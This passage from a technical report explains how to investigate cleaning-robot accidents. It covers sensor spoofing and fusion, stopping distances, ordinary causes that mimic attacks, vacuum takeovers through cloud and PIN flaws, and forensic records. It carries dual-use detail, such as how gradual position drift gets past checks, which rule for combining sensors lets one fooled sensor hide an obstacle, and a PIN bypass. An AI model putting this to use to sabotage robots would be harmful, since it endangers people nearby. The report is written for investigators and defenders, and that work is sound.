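Combining sensors should stop many attacks, because an obstacle missing from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image. But researchers had tested only four of the review's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation under sensor fusion. The papers on the other 55 therefore don't show whether those attacks would work on a robot that combines its sensors.

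A simple case shows what fusion can and can't do. Suppose that over one short movement the wheel encoders measure 10 cm, with a typical error $\sigma_o$ of 2 cm, and lidar scan matching gives 13 cm, with a typical error $\sigma_l$ of 1 cm. A standard way to combine them weights each measurement by the inverse square of its typical error:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_l/\sigma_l^2 + x_o/\sigma_o^2}{1/\sigma_l^2 + 1/\sigma_o^2} = \frac{13 + 10/4}{1 + 1/4} = 12.4 \text{ cm}$$

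If the encoders are right and an attacker added the extra 3 cm, fusion removes only a fifth of the error because the software gives the lidar more weight. After 25 such movements, the robot's estimate of its position is off by 60 cm. As with scan matching, a gradual error can get past checks that would reject a single jump of that size.

Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 12 published attacks for *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, and six failed at first. In one experiment, false GPS signals had no visible effect on a vehicle, partly because its inertial sensors still measured its speed correctly. The attack worked only after the researchers fitted a simpler receiver and changed the settings to give more weight to GPS and less to the inertial sensors.

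On average, the 12 attacks needed 4.4 kinds of precondition, such as a certain type of vehicle, sensor arrangement or software version. Once the researchers met these conditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 succeeded. They then checked 30,059 logs from real users and found that an average of 57% of the vehicles' configurations were vulnerable.

That percentage is weak evidence about cleaning robots. All but 101 of the logs came from users of PX4, a program widely used on drones. In the 101 logs from its rival, ArduPilot, no configuration met all the conditions for a crash under eight of the 12 attacks. Half of the 12 were also worst-case versions that would require more control over the sensors than anyone has demonstrated.

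Sound that disturbed the inertial sensors brought down a drone but had no harmful effect on a wheeled rover, which doesn't have to balance itself in the air. A cleaning robot won't fall over either, but a false rotation reading could still give it the wrong heading. Drones often carry two or three inertial sensors and can switch to an undisturbed one. iRobot's product page for the Create 3 lists one gyroscope and one accelerometer, so that robot has no spare.

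#### Attacks designed to get past fusion

In benchmark tests, sensor fusion made perception more robust against attacks on a single sensor. Zhang and colleagues accept this evidence but argue that an attacker who knows about the fusion can adapt. They cite three methods that can still bias the combined estimate: an object shaped to mislead camera and lidar together, false lidar points placed where the lidar will be given more weight than the camera, and false GPS signals sent when the other sensors' readings are least certain.

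In *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) argue that attackers can target sensor fusion itself, because software that checks for agreement between two sensors will accept a false object that appears in both. Only seven of the studies involved attacks on fusion, and only 15 included real-world tests.

To support the argument, the researchers inserted a picture of a pedestrian into recorded camera images and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene. But the researchers did not shine light at a physical sensor. A real attacker would have to align the two false signals to within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds, and the camera's infrared filter would weaken one of them. The experiment is also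 a weak test of sensor fusion. The same review elsewhere describes the detector, PointPillars, as a program that processes lidar data, so the lidar points alone might have produced the result.

Fusion makes attacks harder, but the studies don't show by how much. For a cleaning robot, that also depends on the rule for combining sensor readings. If the robot stops when *any* sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker can create a false obstacle by fooling one sensor but has to fool all of them to hide a real one. If it stops only when *all* its sensors agree, fooling one is enough to hide an obstacle. An investigator should ask the maker which rule applies to stopping, since the robot may use a different one to build its map.

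### How much room the robots need to stop

A robot moving at speed $v$ travels on for a delay $t$ while it processes a reading, and then brakes at a rate $a$. Its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table combines published specifications with illustrative values, which are marked with an asterisk. The vacuum has the Xiaomi's weight and the Create 3's speed and acceleration limits, and is assumed to brake as hard as it accelerates. The scrubber has the weight and top speed of Kärcher's machine.

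| | Home vacuum | Floor scrubber |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 3.5 kg | 285 kg |
| Speed | 0.306 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Delay | 0.1 s* | 0.3 s* |
| Braking | 0.9 m/s² | 1.0 m/s²* |
| Stopping distance | 8 cm | 80 cm |
| Kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ | 0.16 J | 143 J |

The scrubber's delay is longer because its readings may pass through a map and a planner. If a wet floor halved its braking, it would need 1.3 m to stop.

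An investigator should replace the illustrative values with measurements from the machine. The International Electrotechnical Commission has a safety standard specifically for robotic scrubbers, *Automatic floor treatment machines for commercial use* (2021). A 2026 draft specifies how to measure stopping distance, including the obstacles and lighting to use, so the maker may already have a test report.

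### Drift towards a stair edge

Suppose a robot vacuum's map marks a staircase to avoid, and an attacker shifts the robot's estimated position by a metre. The robot then misjudges the staircase's location by a metre and drives up to the edge. The SLAMSpoof and D-SLAMSpoof experiments produced larger position errors, though not on a cleaning robot.

Xu and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as having more than one round: a false position changes the robot's movement, and the movement changes what its sensors measure next. At the edge, a working cliff sensor detects no floor at the robot's true position, and the cliff reflex, which doesn't use the map, moves the robot away.

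The reflex works only if the robot stops in time. According to iRobot, the Create 3's centre of gravity is in front of its main wheels, and a small front wheel supports it. The robot would therefore tip forward once the front wheel passed the edge, even with both main wheels still on the floor. Including the illustrative delay, it needs 8 cm to stop at its limited speed and 16 cm at full speed. A user can turn off the speed limit, but iRobot says the robot restores all its safety features during its built-in autonomous behaviours.

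Position drift alone could bring a robot vacuum to the stairs but should not make it fall down them. A fall needs a second failure, such as a cliff sensor that doesn't detect the edge, or a push from behind. The robot could also fall while backing away from a bump, but its limit on reversing reduces that risk. According to iRobot, the limit also takes effect at once when someone lifts the robot and puts it down elsewhere, because the floor behind it is no longer known to be safe.

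Safety reactions can also be faulty. Kim and colleagues traced the success of four attacks to design flaws in drones' fail-safe logic, the code meant to protect them from bad sensor readings. An investigator should therefore find out which safety reactions ran just before a fall, and not assume that they helped.

A scrubber has less margin because, by the figures above, its drop sensor would have to detect the edge at least 80 cm before the front wheels reach it. A drop sensor that uses a laser may also share a weakness with the lidar, so one source of light might both cause the drift and hide the edge. Doing both would be difficult because the two sensors point in different directions and may filter light differently.

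A drop also adds far more energy than the motors do. Falling a height $h$ adds $mgh$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. This equals the robot's kinetic energy while driving when $h = v^2/2g$, which is only 5 cm at one metre per second. An 18 cm stair would add about 500 joules to the scrubber's 143. The same stair would add about 6 joules to the vacuum, nearly forty times its kinetic energy while driving.

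### A person the camera misses

If a vacuum's camera fails to recognise a person's foot, other things can still limit the harm. The Create 3 slows down when its infrared sensors detect something close in front, and backs away when its bumper registers contact. A first contact at 0.16 joules is unlikely to injure an adult.

The more serious danger is that the person trips. A 70 kg adult walking at 1.4 m/s has about 69 joules of kinetic energy, more than 400 times as much as the vacuum, so the severity of the fall depends on the person's movement and surroundings. A robot that has stopped correctly in a dark hallway can be as dangerous as one that is still moving. The investigator should therefore establish whether the robot hit the person or the person walked into the robot before looking for a missed detection.

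A scrubber's bumper reacts too late to protect a person. If the bumper is the first sensor to detect someone, the machine continues at full speed for 0.3 seconds and then brakes, travelling 80 cm after first contact if nothing else slows it. Protection therefore has to come from sensors that work at a distance. An attack that fools only the camera may achieve little, because a scrubber's lidar and depth camera can detect an obstacle without recognising it as a person.

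An attack doesn't have to hide the person completely, however. It only has to delay detection until the scrubber no longer has room to stop. With the same illustrative delay and braking, the result depends on how far away the person is when the software first registers them:

| Distance at detection | Speed at contact | Energy at contact |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cm or more | 0 | 0 |
| 60 cm | 0.63 m/s | 57 J |
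| 50 cm | 0.77 m/s | 86 J |
| 30 cm or less | 1.0 m/s | 143 J |

Late data can therefore be as harmful as false data. In another test on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar by one second, and a detector that combined lidar and camera missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. On the scrubber, a one-second delay would turn a detection at 1.5 m into one at 50 cm. Halving the machine's speed would cut its stopping distance to about 28 cm and its energy to 36 joules, so a speed limit in busy areas protects people whatever caused the delay.

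### A false wall across a doorway

Blocking a doorway requires the least from an attacker, because fooling one sensor may be enough and the false points don't have to form a wall. If a doorway is 80 cm wide and the robot is 35 cm wide, two false obstacles evenly spaced across the doorway leave three gaps of about 27 cm, all too narrow for the robot.

How long the attack must last depends on how the robot's software updates its map. If the software keeps an obstacle until the end of the run, a brief attack could make the robot treat the doorway as blocked for the rest of that run. If the software clears a square of the map when later laser beams pass through that square, the attacker has to maintain the false points whenever the robot can scan the doorway.

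A false reading usually leaves a room uncleaned. It can lead to an accident if someone trips over a scrubber that has stopped in the doorway, or if the scrubber blocks the way out during an evacuation. A detour can also be dangerous if it takes the scrubber past a staircase or over the flat base of a display that its lidar can't detect. This fits the review's finding that an error which indirectly alters the robot's decisions leads to a collision only in particular circumstances. An attacker would have to know the building well or be lucky to cause an accident this way.

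Li, He and colleagues (2019) studied a deliberate version of the detour in *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance*. In their simulations, an attacking robot first stood in another robot's way to observe how it avoided obstacles. The attacker then used its own position to steer that robot into a trap, such as a hole or a cage. The researchers assumed that the attacker moves faster than its target and observes it without error. A person can easily walk faster than a cleaning robot, but nobody can observe one without error.

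In this method, the attacker is a real obstacle that every sensor measures correctly and the software avoids as designed. If someone used it to steer a scrubber towards an escalator, the sensor data would contain no false readings, and the evidence would be the attacker's own movements in the lidar scans or on security footage.

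## Ordinary causes, remote takeovers and known cases of interference

Most of the errors described so far can also happen without an attacker. Sunlight can blind a camera, a mirror can make a pillar appear in the wrong place, and a software bug can steer a robot into a display stand even when its sensor data is correct. The sensors and software may also have worked correctly while a stranger drove the robot through its app. An investigator who suspects a sensor attack therefore has to weigh it against an ordinary cause and a remote takeover.

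People who report an accident often already have a theory about its cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to investigate 12 past software incidents in driverless mining trucks. The written reports sometimes named a suspected cause, and the time they gave could be several minutes late. In one case, a single agent that had the whole report followed a misleading theory. In another, only the agent assigned to test the reporter's theory produced a fully correct explanation. Twelve incidents is a small sample, but the lesson is easy to apply. If a shop manager says that someone hacked the scrubber, the investigator can write down what the machine did and when, keep the hacking theory separate, and test it alongside other explanations.

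### Ordinary causes and the attacks they resemble

| Ordinary cause | Attack it resembles | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | Jamming of a camera, depth camera or cliff sensor | The direction of the glare matches the sun's position at that time |
| Dark floor | Jamming of a cliff sensor | The false drop stays at one place on the floor, day and night |
| Glass or mirror | Spoofing of a lidar | The false surface is the mirror image of a real one |
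| Dirty lens | Jamming | The fault turns with the robot and ends when someone cleans the lens |
| Another robot's lidar | Jamming or spoofing of a lidar | A few stray points appear, and only while the other robot is running nearby |
| Worn wheel | Spoofing that slowly shifts the position | The error grows with distance in every room |
| Outdated map | Spoofing that adds or removes an obstacle | Security footage shows that someone really moved the obstacle |
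| Software bug | Any of the three attacks | Other robots with the same software version make the same error elsewhere |

None of these observations is conclusive alone. Someone can also wait for a sunny afternoon to shine a lamp at a robot, for example.

**Sunlight** is the easiest to check, because astronomical tables give the sun's direction and height for any date and time. If the top of a window is a height $h$ above the floor and the sun is at an angle $e$ above the horizon, direct sunlight reaches at most $h/\tan e$ into the room. For a window whose top is 2 m above the floor, that is 5.5 m when the sun is at 20° and 1.7 m when it is at 50°. A vacuum that lost its camera image eight metres from such a window at midday in summer was not in direct sunlight, though a polished floor may have reflected some. Bearings to the light source from different points along the robot's path also help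 distinguish the sun from a lamp. They cross at a lamp but are parallel for the sun because it is so far away.

A **dark floor** affects the cliff sensors one after another as the robot crosses its edge, whereas a light that someone switches on affects every sensor it reaches at once. If two sensors are 20 cm apart across the front of a vacuum, and the vacuum meets the edge of a black rug at 30° from square-on, the second sensor reaches the rug after the vacuum travels another $20 \times \tan 30° \approx 12$ cm, which takes about 0.4 seconds at the Create 3's limited speed.

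A robot that detects a drop where there is none usually stops or turns away. Owners create a greater danger when they tape over the cliff sensors so that the robot will clean a dark rug, because it may then drive off a stair. The same tape would be a sensor attack if a visitor had put it there, so the investigator has to ask the owner about it before looking for anyone else.

Mirrors create false surfaces in lidar data at predictable places. If a mirror runs along the line $x = 0$ on a floor plan and a pillar stands at $(3, 4)$, a phantom pillar appears at $(-3, 4)$. The investigator can reflect the floor plan across the mirror and check whether the false points match any real object. If a false wall has no real counterpart, a flat mirror doesn't explain it. Clear glass is less consistent because a beam that hits it squarely may return, while a slanted beam passes through or bounces away.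 A glass door can therefore appear and disappear as the robot moves, without anyone spoofing the lidar. An ultrasonic sensor should still detect the door.

**Another robot's lidar** rarely causes a long disturbance. Suppose two lidars rotate at unrelated speeds, and each sends and receives light within a one-degree angle. They point at each other for only about $1/360 \times 1/360$ of the time, which affects roughly one measurement in 130,000. If the speeds are nearly equal, the stray readings come in bursts. At 5.00 and 5.01 turns per second, a burst would recur every 100 seconds. Reflections off walls add a few more stray readings. But if a lidar returns random points for ten seconds straight, something is probably shining at it continuously, or the lidar is faulty.

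A **worn wheel** can cause a large error. The software calculates distance from the number of turns and the wheel's original circumference. If the left wheel has worn down by 1% and both wheels make the same number of turns, the left one rolls about 10 cm less than the right over ten metres. With the wheels 25 cm apart, the robot turns $0.1/0.25 = 0.4$ radians, or 23°, while its encoders indicate a straight line. Scan matching normally corrects this error. The inertial sensor registers the turn and so disagrees with the encoders, whereas the two would agree if the lidar were spoofed.

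**Outdated maps** matter most in a shopping centre, where shops move displays and put up seasonal decorations. A scrubber may then match its scans to the wrong features and misjudge its position. The mismatch starts on the day of the change and recurs on every run until someone updates the map, so the investigator should ask the centre for its work orders.

Kärcher's scrubber finds its starting position from a printed code on the wall. If a decorator rehangs the code 50 cm to the left, the machine could start its route with a 50 cm error. A saboteur who moved the code the same way would cause the same readings, so investigators could tell the two apart only from security footage, fingerprints or a witness.

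### The stop sign on a billboard

Ordinary images can also fool a perception model by accident. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a Tesla that braked hard on a real road because its Autopilot software recognised a stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard. The camera recorded the billboard correctly, as it would an adversarial object. The model also correctly identified the picture's resemblance to a stop sign, but it lacked the context that tells a driver to ignore it.

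The billboard was an ordinary cause, because it was an advertisement and nobody had put it up to stop cars. The camera images would have been identical if someone had put it up to make cars brake, so an investigator would need to know who had put it up, when and why, and whether other cars with the same software also braked there. A life-size photograph of a person near the floor of a shop could have a similar effect on a scrubber that recognises people by camera.

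Feng and colleagues also analysed a simulated accident in which the software's settings mattered as much as the object ahead. A car stopped in the middle of a roundabout because a red truck in front of it shared some features with a red traffic light. The model estimated only about a 20% probability that the car needed to brake, but the software was set to brake at anything above 10%. The car drove through normally when the researchers either removed the truck or raised this threshold to 50%. Raising the maximum speed made no difference.

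The truck caused this without a special pattern. An investigator who finds a suspicious object can therefore replace it with a plain one of similar size and colour. If the robot makes the same mistake, the object's design probably didn't matter, and the maker should check the robot's thresholds. If only the original object causes the mistake, someone may have designed it to do so, though an ordinary pattern could also have this effect by chance.

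### How often software bugs look like attacks

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) classified 499 bugs from two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. They read the code changes and discussions behind each fix to identify the bug's cause, its symptom and the part of the software it affected. The total includes some duplicates, and removing them lowers Autoware's count from 256 to 211.

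The two most common causes were faulty algorithms (139 bugs) and wrong configuration (136). Many configuration bugs could never have caused a crash, since 79 of them only prevented developers from building or installing the software. The bugs that directly affected driving numbered 140, or 28%:

| Symptom | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Speed control | 42 |
| Planned or predicted path | 30 |
| Lane position and navigation | 25 |
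| Stopping and parking | 15 |
| Turning | 9 |
| Vehicle's own position | 8 |
| Traffic lights | 7 |
| Handling of detected obstacles | 4 |

The location of these bugs is more useful to an investigator than their number. Of the 140 driving bugs, 90 affected planning, which comes after perception. With a planning bug, the lidar may measure the bench correctly and the software may mark it in the right square, but the planner still sends the robot into it. A sensor attack or an adversarial object would normally have caused an error before that stage. The eight position errors are harder to distinguish from spoofing because they cause the same symptoms. The investigator would have to run the recorded scans through a corrected version of the software and see whether the position error disappears.

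These figures count fixes, so they don't show how often a bug makes a vehicle crash. Only five bug reports explicitly mentioned a safety or security problem, but Garcia and colleagues think many of the driving bugs probably affect safety. The proportions may differ for cleaning robots, whose planners are simpler than a car's.

Bugs in how software manages its internal state could also be mistaken for an attack. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that fixes to state management were most common for errors in stopping and parking and errors in processing obstacles, with 23 fixes for each. If a scrubber's software fails to clear an old "obstacle ahead" state, for instance, the machine might stop in an empty corridor as if someone had spoofed its lidar, but the raw scans would show no obstacle.

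Software bugs can cause collisions without an attack, at least in simulation. *DriveFuzz* (2022) searched automatically for driving situations that make self-driving software fail. It found 34 bugs, about three quarters of them through a collision. To trace the causes, the researchers replayed each recording and checked whether the sensors had read the surroundings accurately. Three of the bugs were in the simulator, so a collision that recurs in a replay may come from the replay software.

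A bug is also tied to a software version rather than to a place or a person, so the investigator should ask whether the problem began after an update, whether the maker has since fixed something similar, and whether other customers have reported it.

### Remote takeover as a separate explanation

The intruder in a remote takeover could be in another country, so a search of the building for lamps, mirrors or strangers would find nothing. Takeovers of home vacuums have happened to customers, unlike accidents caused by sensor attacks.

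#### Ecovacs, 2024

ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) describes three intrusions into Deebot X2 vacuums in the United States. On 24 May, a lawyer in Minnesota saw in the app that a stranger was using his vacuum's live camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon moved again and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker. On the same day, someone steered another X2 around a home in Los Angeles and chased the owner's dog with it. Five days later, an intruder shouted abuse through a robot in El Paso, Texas, until its owner unplugged it. The article mentions no injuries.

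Ecovacs told the Minnesota owner that the intruder had probably used a password stolen from another website, and said it had found no breach of its own systems. But a stolen password should not have been enough, because a four-digit PIN also protected the camera and the remote control. The security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown in December 2023 that only the app checked the PIN, so an intruder could bypass it. The intruder may have logged in with the stolen password and then bypassed the PIN, though nobody has publicly proved this.

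The researchers had also found a Bluetooth flaw that gave full access to the robot from more than 100 metres away. ABC News considers it an unlikely cause of intrusions in cities so far apart. The flaw would be a more plausible cause if only one robot in a building misbehaved. ECOVACS's *Security Advisory* (2024) of 19 November lists software versions that fix the Bluetooth flaw. A second *Security Advisory* (2024), dated 17 December, almost seven months after the intrusions, states that a new app version and a change to the company's servers fixed the PIN check.

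CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025) that an attacker could combine several of the flaws to take complete control of some robots. It listed no fix for one of them. The agency later warned, in *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, of further flaws that could let an attacker install a malicious update. Such an attacker might also alter or delete the robot's own logs, so a clean log on the robot doesn't rule out such a takeover.

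Commercial machines also have flaws of this sort. According to JVN's *Multiple vulnerabilities in DEEBOT PRO M1, DEEBOT PRO K1VAC and ECOVACS PRO* (2026), a notice on Japan's public vulnerability database, an attacker could connect to two Ecovacs cleaning robots without logging in and operate them. The Japanese supplier said it had notified all users and updated all the affected machines.

The severity scores in that notice are a poor guide to physical danger because they measure effects on data and computer services, not the harm a moving robot could do to people. The flaw that let a stranger operate the robot scored 5.3 out of 10, while one that exposed its floor map and logs scored 7.5.

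#### DJI Romo, 2026

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). He told The Verge (*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*) that he could drive the robots, watch and listen through them, and follow them as they mapped people's homes. He said he had tested the driving and the live feeds with a friend.

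The evidence that Azdoufal could drive the robots remotely is weaker than the evidence that he could retrieve their maps. In a live demonstration, he retrieved an accurate floor plan of a journalist's home using only the robot's serial number. By then, DJI had blocked him from driving it or using its camera, so the reporter couldn't check those claims on that robot. In its statement to The Verge, DJI acknowledged a theoretical risk of unauthorised access to live video but did not mention movement.

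DJI says it released fixes on 8 and 10 February. It first told The Verge that it had solved the problem, but about half an hour later the demonstration showed thousands of robots still sending data. Azdoufal lost access the next day but said other flaws remained, including one that let owners view their own video without a PIN. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says the activity it found came mainly from security researchers and that it has no evidence of misuse. On a later page, *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, it says the testing firm TÜV SÜD examined one Romo model and the app and found only low-risk problems, which DJI has since fixed.

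#### Shark, 2026

In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as tokay0 disclosed a flaw that could have let someone run commands with full administrator rights on other people's Shark vacuums. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the flaw exposed live camera feeds, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says an attacker might have been able to control affected robots. Movement is therefore a realistic part of the risk.

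In one day, the researcher counted about 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one cloud region, and 44% of those devices responded in a way that suggested they would accept such commands. He tested the attack only on robots he had bought himself. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against customers, as Vacuum Wars also notes. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, received the report in March and said in July, after publication, that it had "completely addressed" the flaw.

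#### Telling a takeover from a sensor attack

The clearest sign of a takeover is movement that the robot's own data doesn't explain. When someone drives the robot remotely, the wheel commands don't follow the planned path, and the robot may leave its cleaning program altogether. A robot with a spoofed lidar usually still plans a path that fits the false readings. The maker's servers may also have recorded a login or a remote-control session. Ecovacs, for example, told the Minnesota owner that it had identified the intruder's IP address.

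The kind of accident an intruder can cause depends on how much access they have to the system. If they can only use the app's remote control, the vacuum's cliff reflex may still override a command to drive down the stairs, but an intruder who can run their own software on the robot might be able to switch the reflex off. The investigator should therefore ask the maker which safety reactions remain active under remote control and test this on an identical robot.

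An intruder who merely watches may never be noticed. The 2024 victims knew that something was wrong because the robots shouted at them.

### Accidents linked to interference

Deliberate interference has damaged machines, but the best-known cases involve satellite navigation, which cleaning robots don't use indoors. Four accidents are often cited, and the evidence for interference varies widely among them.

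**Hong Kong drone show.** Forty-six drones fell into Victoria Harbour during a light show on 27 October 2018. The Hong Kong Tourism Board, which organised the event, said that someone had jammed the drones' GPS signals. Jamming explains the failure of so many drones at once better than separate faults do, though a shared software fault could also affect a whole fleet. This is the strongest of the four cases, but the claim of jamming comes from the organiser, and nobody has publicly established who did it.

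On 10 May 2012, a Camcopter S-100, an unmanned helicopter made by the Austrian company Schiebel, hit its control vehicle near Incheon, South Korea, killing an engineer and injuring two other people. South Korea had accused North Korea of jamming GPS in the area at the time. Schiebel said the helicopter could fly safely without GPS because it also had inertial sensors. Jamming may have contributed, but the loss of GPS alone doesn't explain why the inertial sensors failed to prevent the crash.

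The tankers **Front Eagle** and **Adalynn** collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June 2025, during a period of heavy interference with ships' satellite navigation signals. Shortly before the collision, tracking data had falsely shown the Front Eagle on land. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates said preliminary information indicated a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Interference could have contributed to that misjudgement, but its presence in the area doesn't prove that it did. Ships also have radar and lookouts, which don't depend on satellite signals.

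**USS John S. McCain, 2017.** The American destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August, and ten sailors died. People suspected hacking, but the US Navy examined the ship and found no evidence of a cyberattack. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the Navy had not overseen the ship effectively, leaving the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. The control system was confusing and the crew didn't know it well enough, so they moved control of the steering from one console to another without realising it and believed they had lost steering.

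No publicly confirmed accident involving any vehicle or robot has been traced to lidar spoofing or an adversarial object. The Tesla that braked for a billboard is one of the closest real cases, but it was not a deliberate attack.

### Rare, or rarely detected?

The absence of confirmed cases is evidence that these accidents are rare only if investigators would have recognised them. Suppose they examine $n$ accidents and would detect an attack, if there had been one, with probability $s$. If they find none, the share of accidents caused by attacks is, with 95% confidence, below about

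$$\frac{3}{n s}$$

With 300 investigations that would never miss an attack, the upper limit is 1%. If they would detect only one attack in ten, the limit rises to about 10%. For cleaning robots, nobody knows how many investigations there have been or what share of attacks they would detect. Owners rarely have a vacuum's fall investigated, and jamming and spoofing usually leave no trace in the room.

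GPS interference is much easier to detect than interference with a single scrubber. It often affects many receivers at once, and ships broadcast their positions, which anyone can record. Shining a light at one scrubber disturbs only that machine, and perhaps nobody else records it. Accidents involving satellite navigation are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases.

Sensor attacks are also probably rare. Spoofing a lidar takes skill, equipment and knowledge of the route, and most adversarial patches failed on the commercial cars Wang and colleagues tested. A saboteur who wants a scrubber to fall down an escalator could more easily remove the safety barrier or push the machine. An intruder who wants to frighten a family can do it through the robot's speaker. Crude interference, such as covering a sensor or blocking the robot with cardboard, is more plausible, but people may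 dismiss it as a prank or never notice it.

Few elaborate attacks are known, probably because they are rare, but an unknown number of crude ones may have gone undetected. Investigators therefore have no reliable figure for the percentage of accidents caused by attacks. They should initially consider an ordinary cause more likely, because dirt, sunlight, moved furniture and bugs affect robots every day, and then revise that judgement if specific evidence from the accident warrants it.

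## What records survive an accident

Jamming and spoofing rarely leave physical evidence, so an investigator depends mainly on records, most of which exist for other purposes. *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (Mayer, 2026) calls such records "functional data". Carmakers collect them for control, diagnostics, warranty or convenience, so they often lack the context an investigator needs. A cleaning robot's records have the same weakness and are stored in several places. The retention times below are approximate because each maker and building sets its own.

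| Place | What it can show about an attack | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's working memory | Latest readings and running programs | When the power goes off |
| Robot's permanent storage | Logs, maps, sometimes images | When new data overwrite it, often after days or weeks |
| Maker's cloud | Past runs, maps, logins, remote commands | After hours or years, depending on the data |
| Phone app | Recent runs and alerts | When someone deletes the app or resets the phone |
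| Home or building network | Whether the robot exchanged data, and when | At once, unless someone was already recording |
| Security cameras | People, lamps, mirrors, real obstacles | Often after days or weeks |
| The scene | Patterns, mirrors, film or tape on a sensor | Within minutes for sunlight, or at the next clean-up for objects |

Security footage is the best independent check on the robot's own records. Many security cameras pick up near-infrared light at night, so they may show a lamp or laser that nobody in the room could see.

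### Inside the robot

Switching the robot off can destroy evidence. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (2018) notes that a growing number of robot components keep files only in working memory.

The amount of data kept in permanent storage varies greatly between machines. In *Unleash your smart home devices*, Giese and Wegemer found that a Xiaomi vacuum kept several megabytes of logs a day, along with maps made of 5 cm squares. That is probably too little for a full record of its lidar, since a lidar that measures 360 distances ten times a second, at two bytes each, produces about 26 megabytes an hour. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports more than 8.4 gigabytes on a Hookii Neomow robot mower, including logs, maps and camera images.

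A factory reset may not erase this data. The maps and logs on the Xiaomi survived one. Giese also recovered log fragments and room maps from an Ecovacs Deebot 900 that its previous owner had reset, according to Tom's Guide's *Giving Away a Smart Home Device?*. Miele's *Factory defaults* page says that a reset clears the saved maps on its vacuum, but an investigator should still have the memory examined.

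Logs can also record commands from outside. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to nuke smart vacuum* reports that an engineer found a command in his vacuum's log, timestamped at the moment the vacuum stopped working.

If the maker doesn't explain its logs, the investigator can experiment on an identical machine. In *Dial M for Mixer*, Eichhorn and Freiling (2025) performed known actions on a Thermomix kitchen appliance and looked for the traces those actions left. On a vacuum, the investigator could cover a sensor or lift a wheel and see what the log records.

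### The Roomba cloud study

In *So fresh, so clean*, Onik, Alsmadi and colleagues (2024) studied what the maker's cloud stores about a J-series Roomba. They decrypted the traffic from the robot's app on their own phone and found six undocumented interfaces that the app uses to request data. They wrote PyRoomba, which logs in with the owner's account and downloads the data without operating the robot. Opening the ordinary app risks starting the robot by accident, and the app shows only 30 past runs, whereas PyRoomba retrieves them all.

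It recovered:

- **Run history:** start and end times, duration, pauses, area cleaned, software version, and whether someone started the robot remotely, through the app nearby or by hand.
- **Maps:** room outlines, doors, the area covered, the start and end positions, and places where the robot got stuck.
- **Objects:** the label and position of each one. The robot listed those it couldn't identify as "hazards".
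- **Images:** encrypted photographs of obstacles, with readable labels.

The researchers couldn't decrypt the photographs without the master key. The download links lasted about 36 hours, but disappeared earlier if someone reviewed the images. After a factory reset, PyRoomba could no longer retrieve runs from a previous account, although the robot's total run count survived. The method also needs the owner's login, and the team tested it on only one Roomba series.

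They ran the robot six times in two furnished rooms, with no attack:

| Run | Minutes | Area | Objects the robot labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio 1 | 43 | 15.2 m² | 2 shoes, 2 cables, 1 pet waste |
| Studio 2 | 26 | 15.0 m² | 3 cloths, 1 cable, 1 shoe |
| Studio 3 | 36 | 15.1 m² | 3 cables, 2 bags, 2 cloths, 1 shoe |
| Studio 4 | 33 | 13.7 m² | 5 cables, 3 bags, 2 shoes, 1 cloth |
| Bedroom 1 | 21 | 10.4 m² | None |
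| Bedroom 2 | 15 | 8.5 m² | 2 shoes, 1 cable, 1 pet waste |

The robot's detections varied between runs. Onik and colleagues suggest that it may improve with each run, but the variation matters more to an accident investigator. On its first run, the robot missed all the shoes and cables in the bedroom. It also reported pet waste in both rooms, though the paper's description of the rooms' contents includes none. A cable missing from one run's list of detected objects is therefore very weak evidence of an adversarial object.

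The team also staged a crime scene by adding a simulated body and knives to a room. The robot then reported two new hazards where these objects lay, and the area it covered fell from 14.5 to 11.7 m². Comparing runs can therefore reveal that something new was on the floor, even if the robot couldn't identify it. But the robot's count of shoes also rose from two to four and its count of cables fell from five to three, so not every difference between runs reflects a real change.

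The run history would help investigate a remote takeover because it records how each run began. It would help much less in investigating a sensor attack because, apart from the encrypted photographs, the fields the study describes contain no raw sensor data, such as cliff readings. A jammed camera might appear only as a short run or a missed area, which a closed door could also cause.

Other makers may have less data to hand over. CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you* reports that Arlec and Roborock say they keep maps on the robot, while other brands send them to a server.

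### What network traffic reveals

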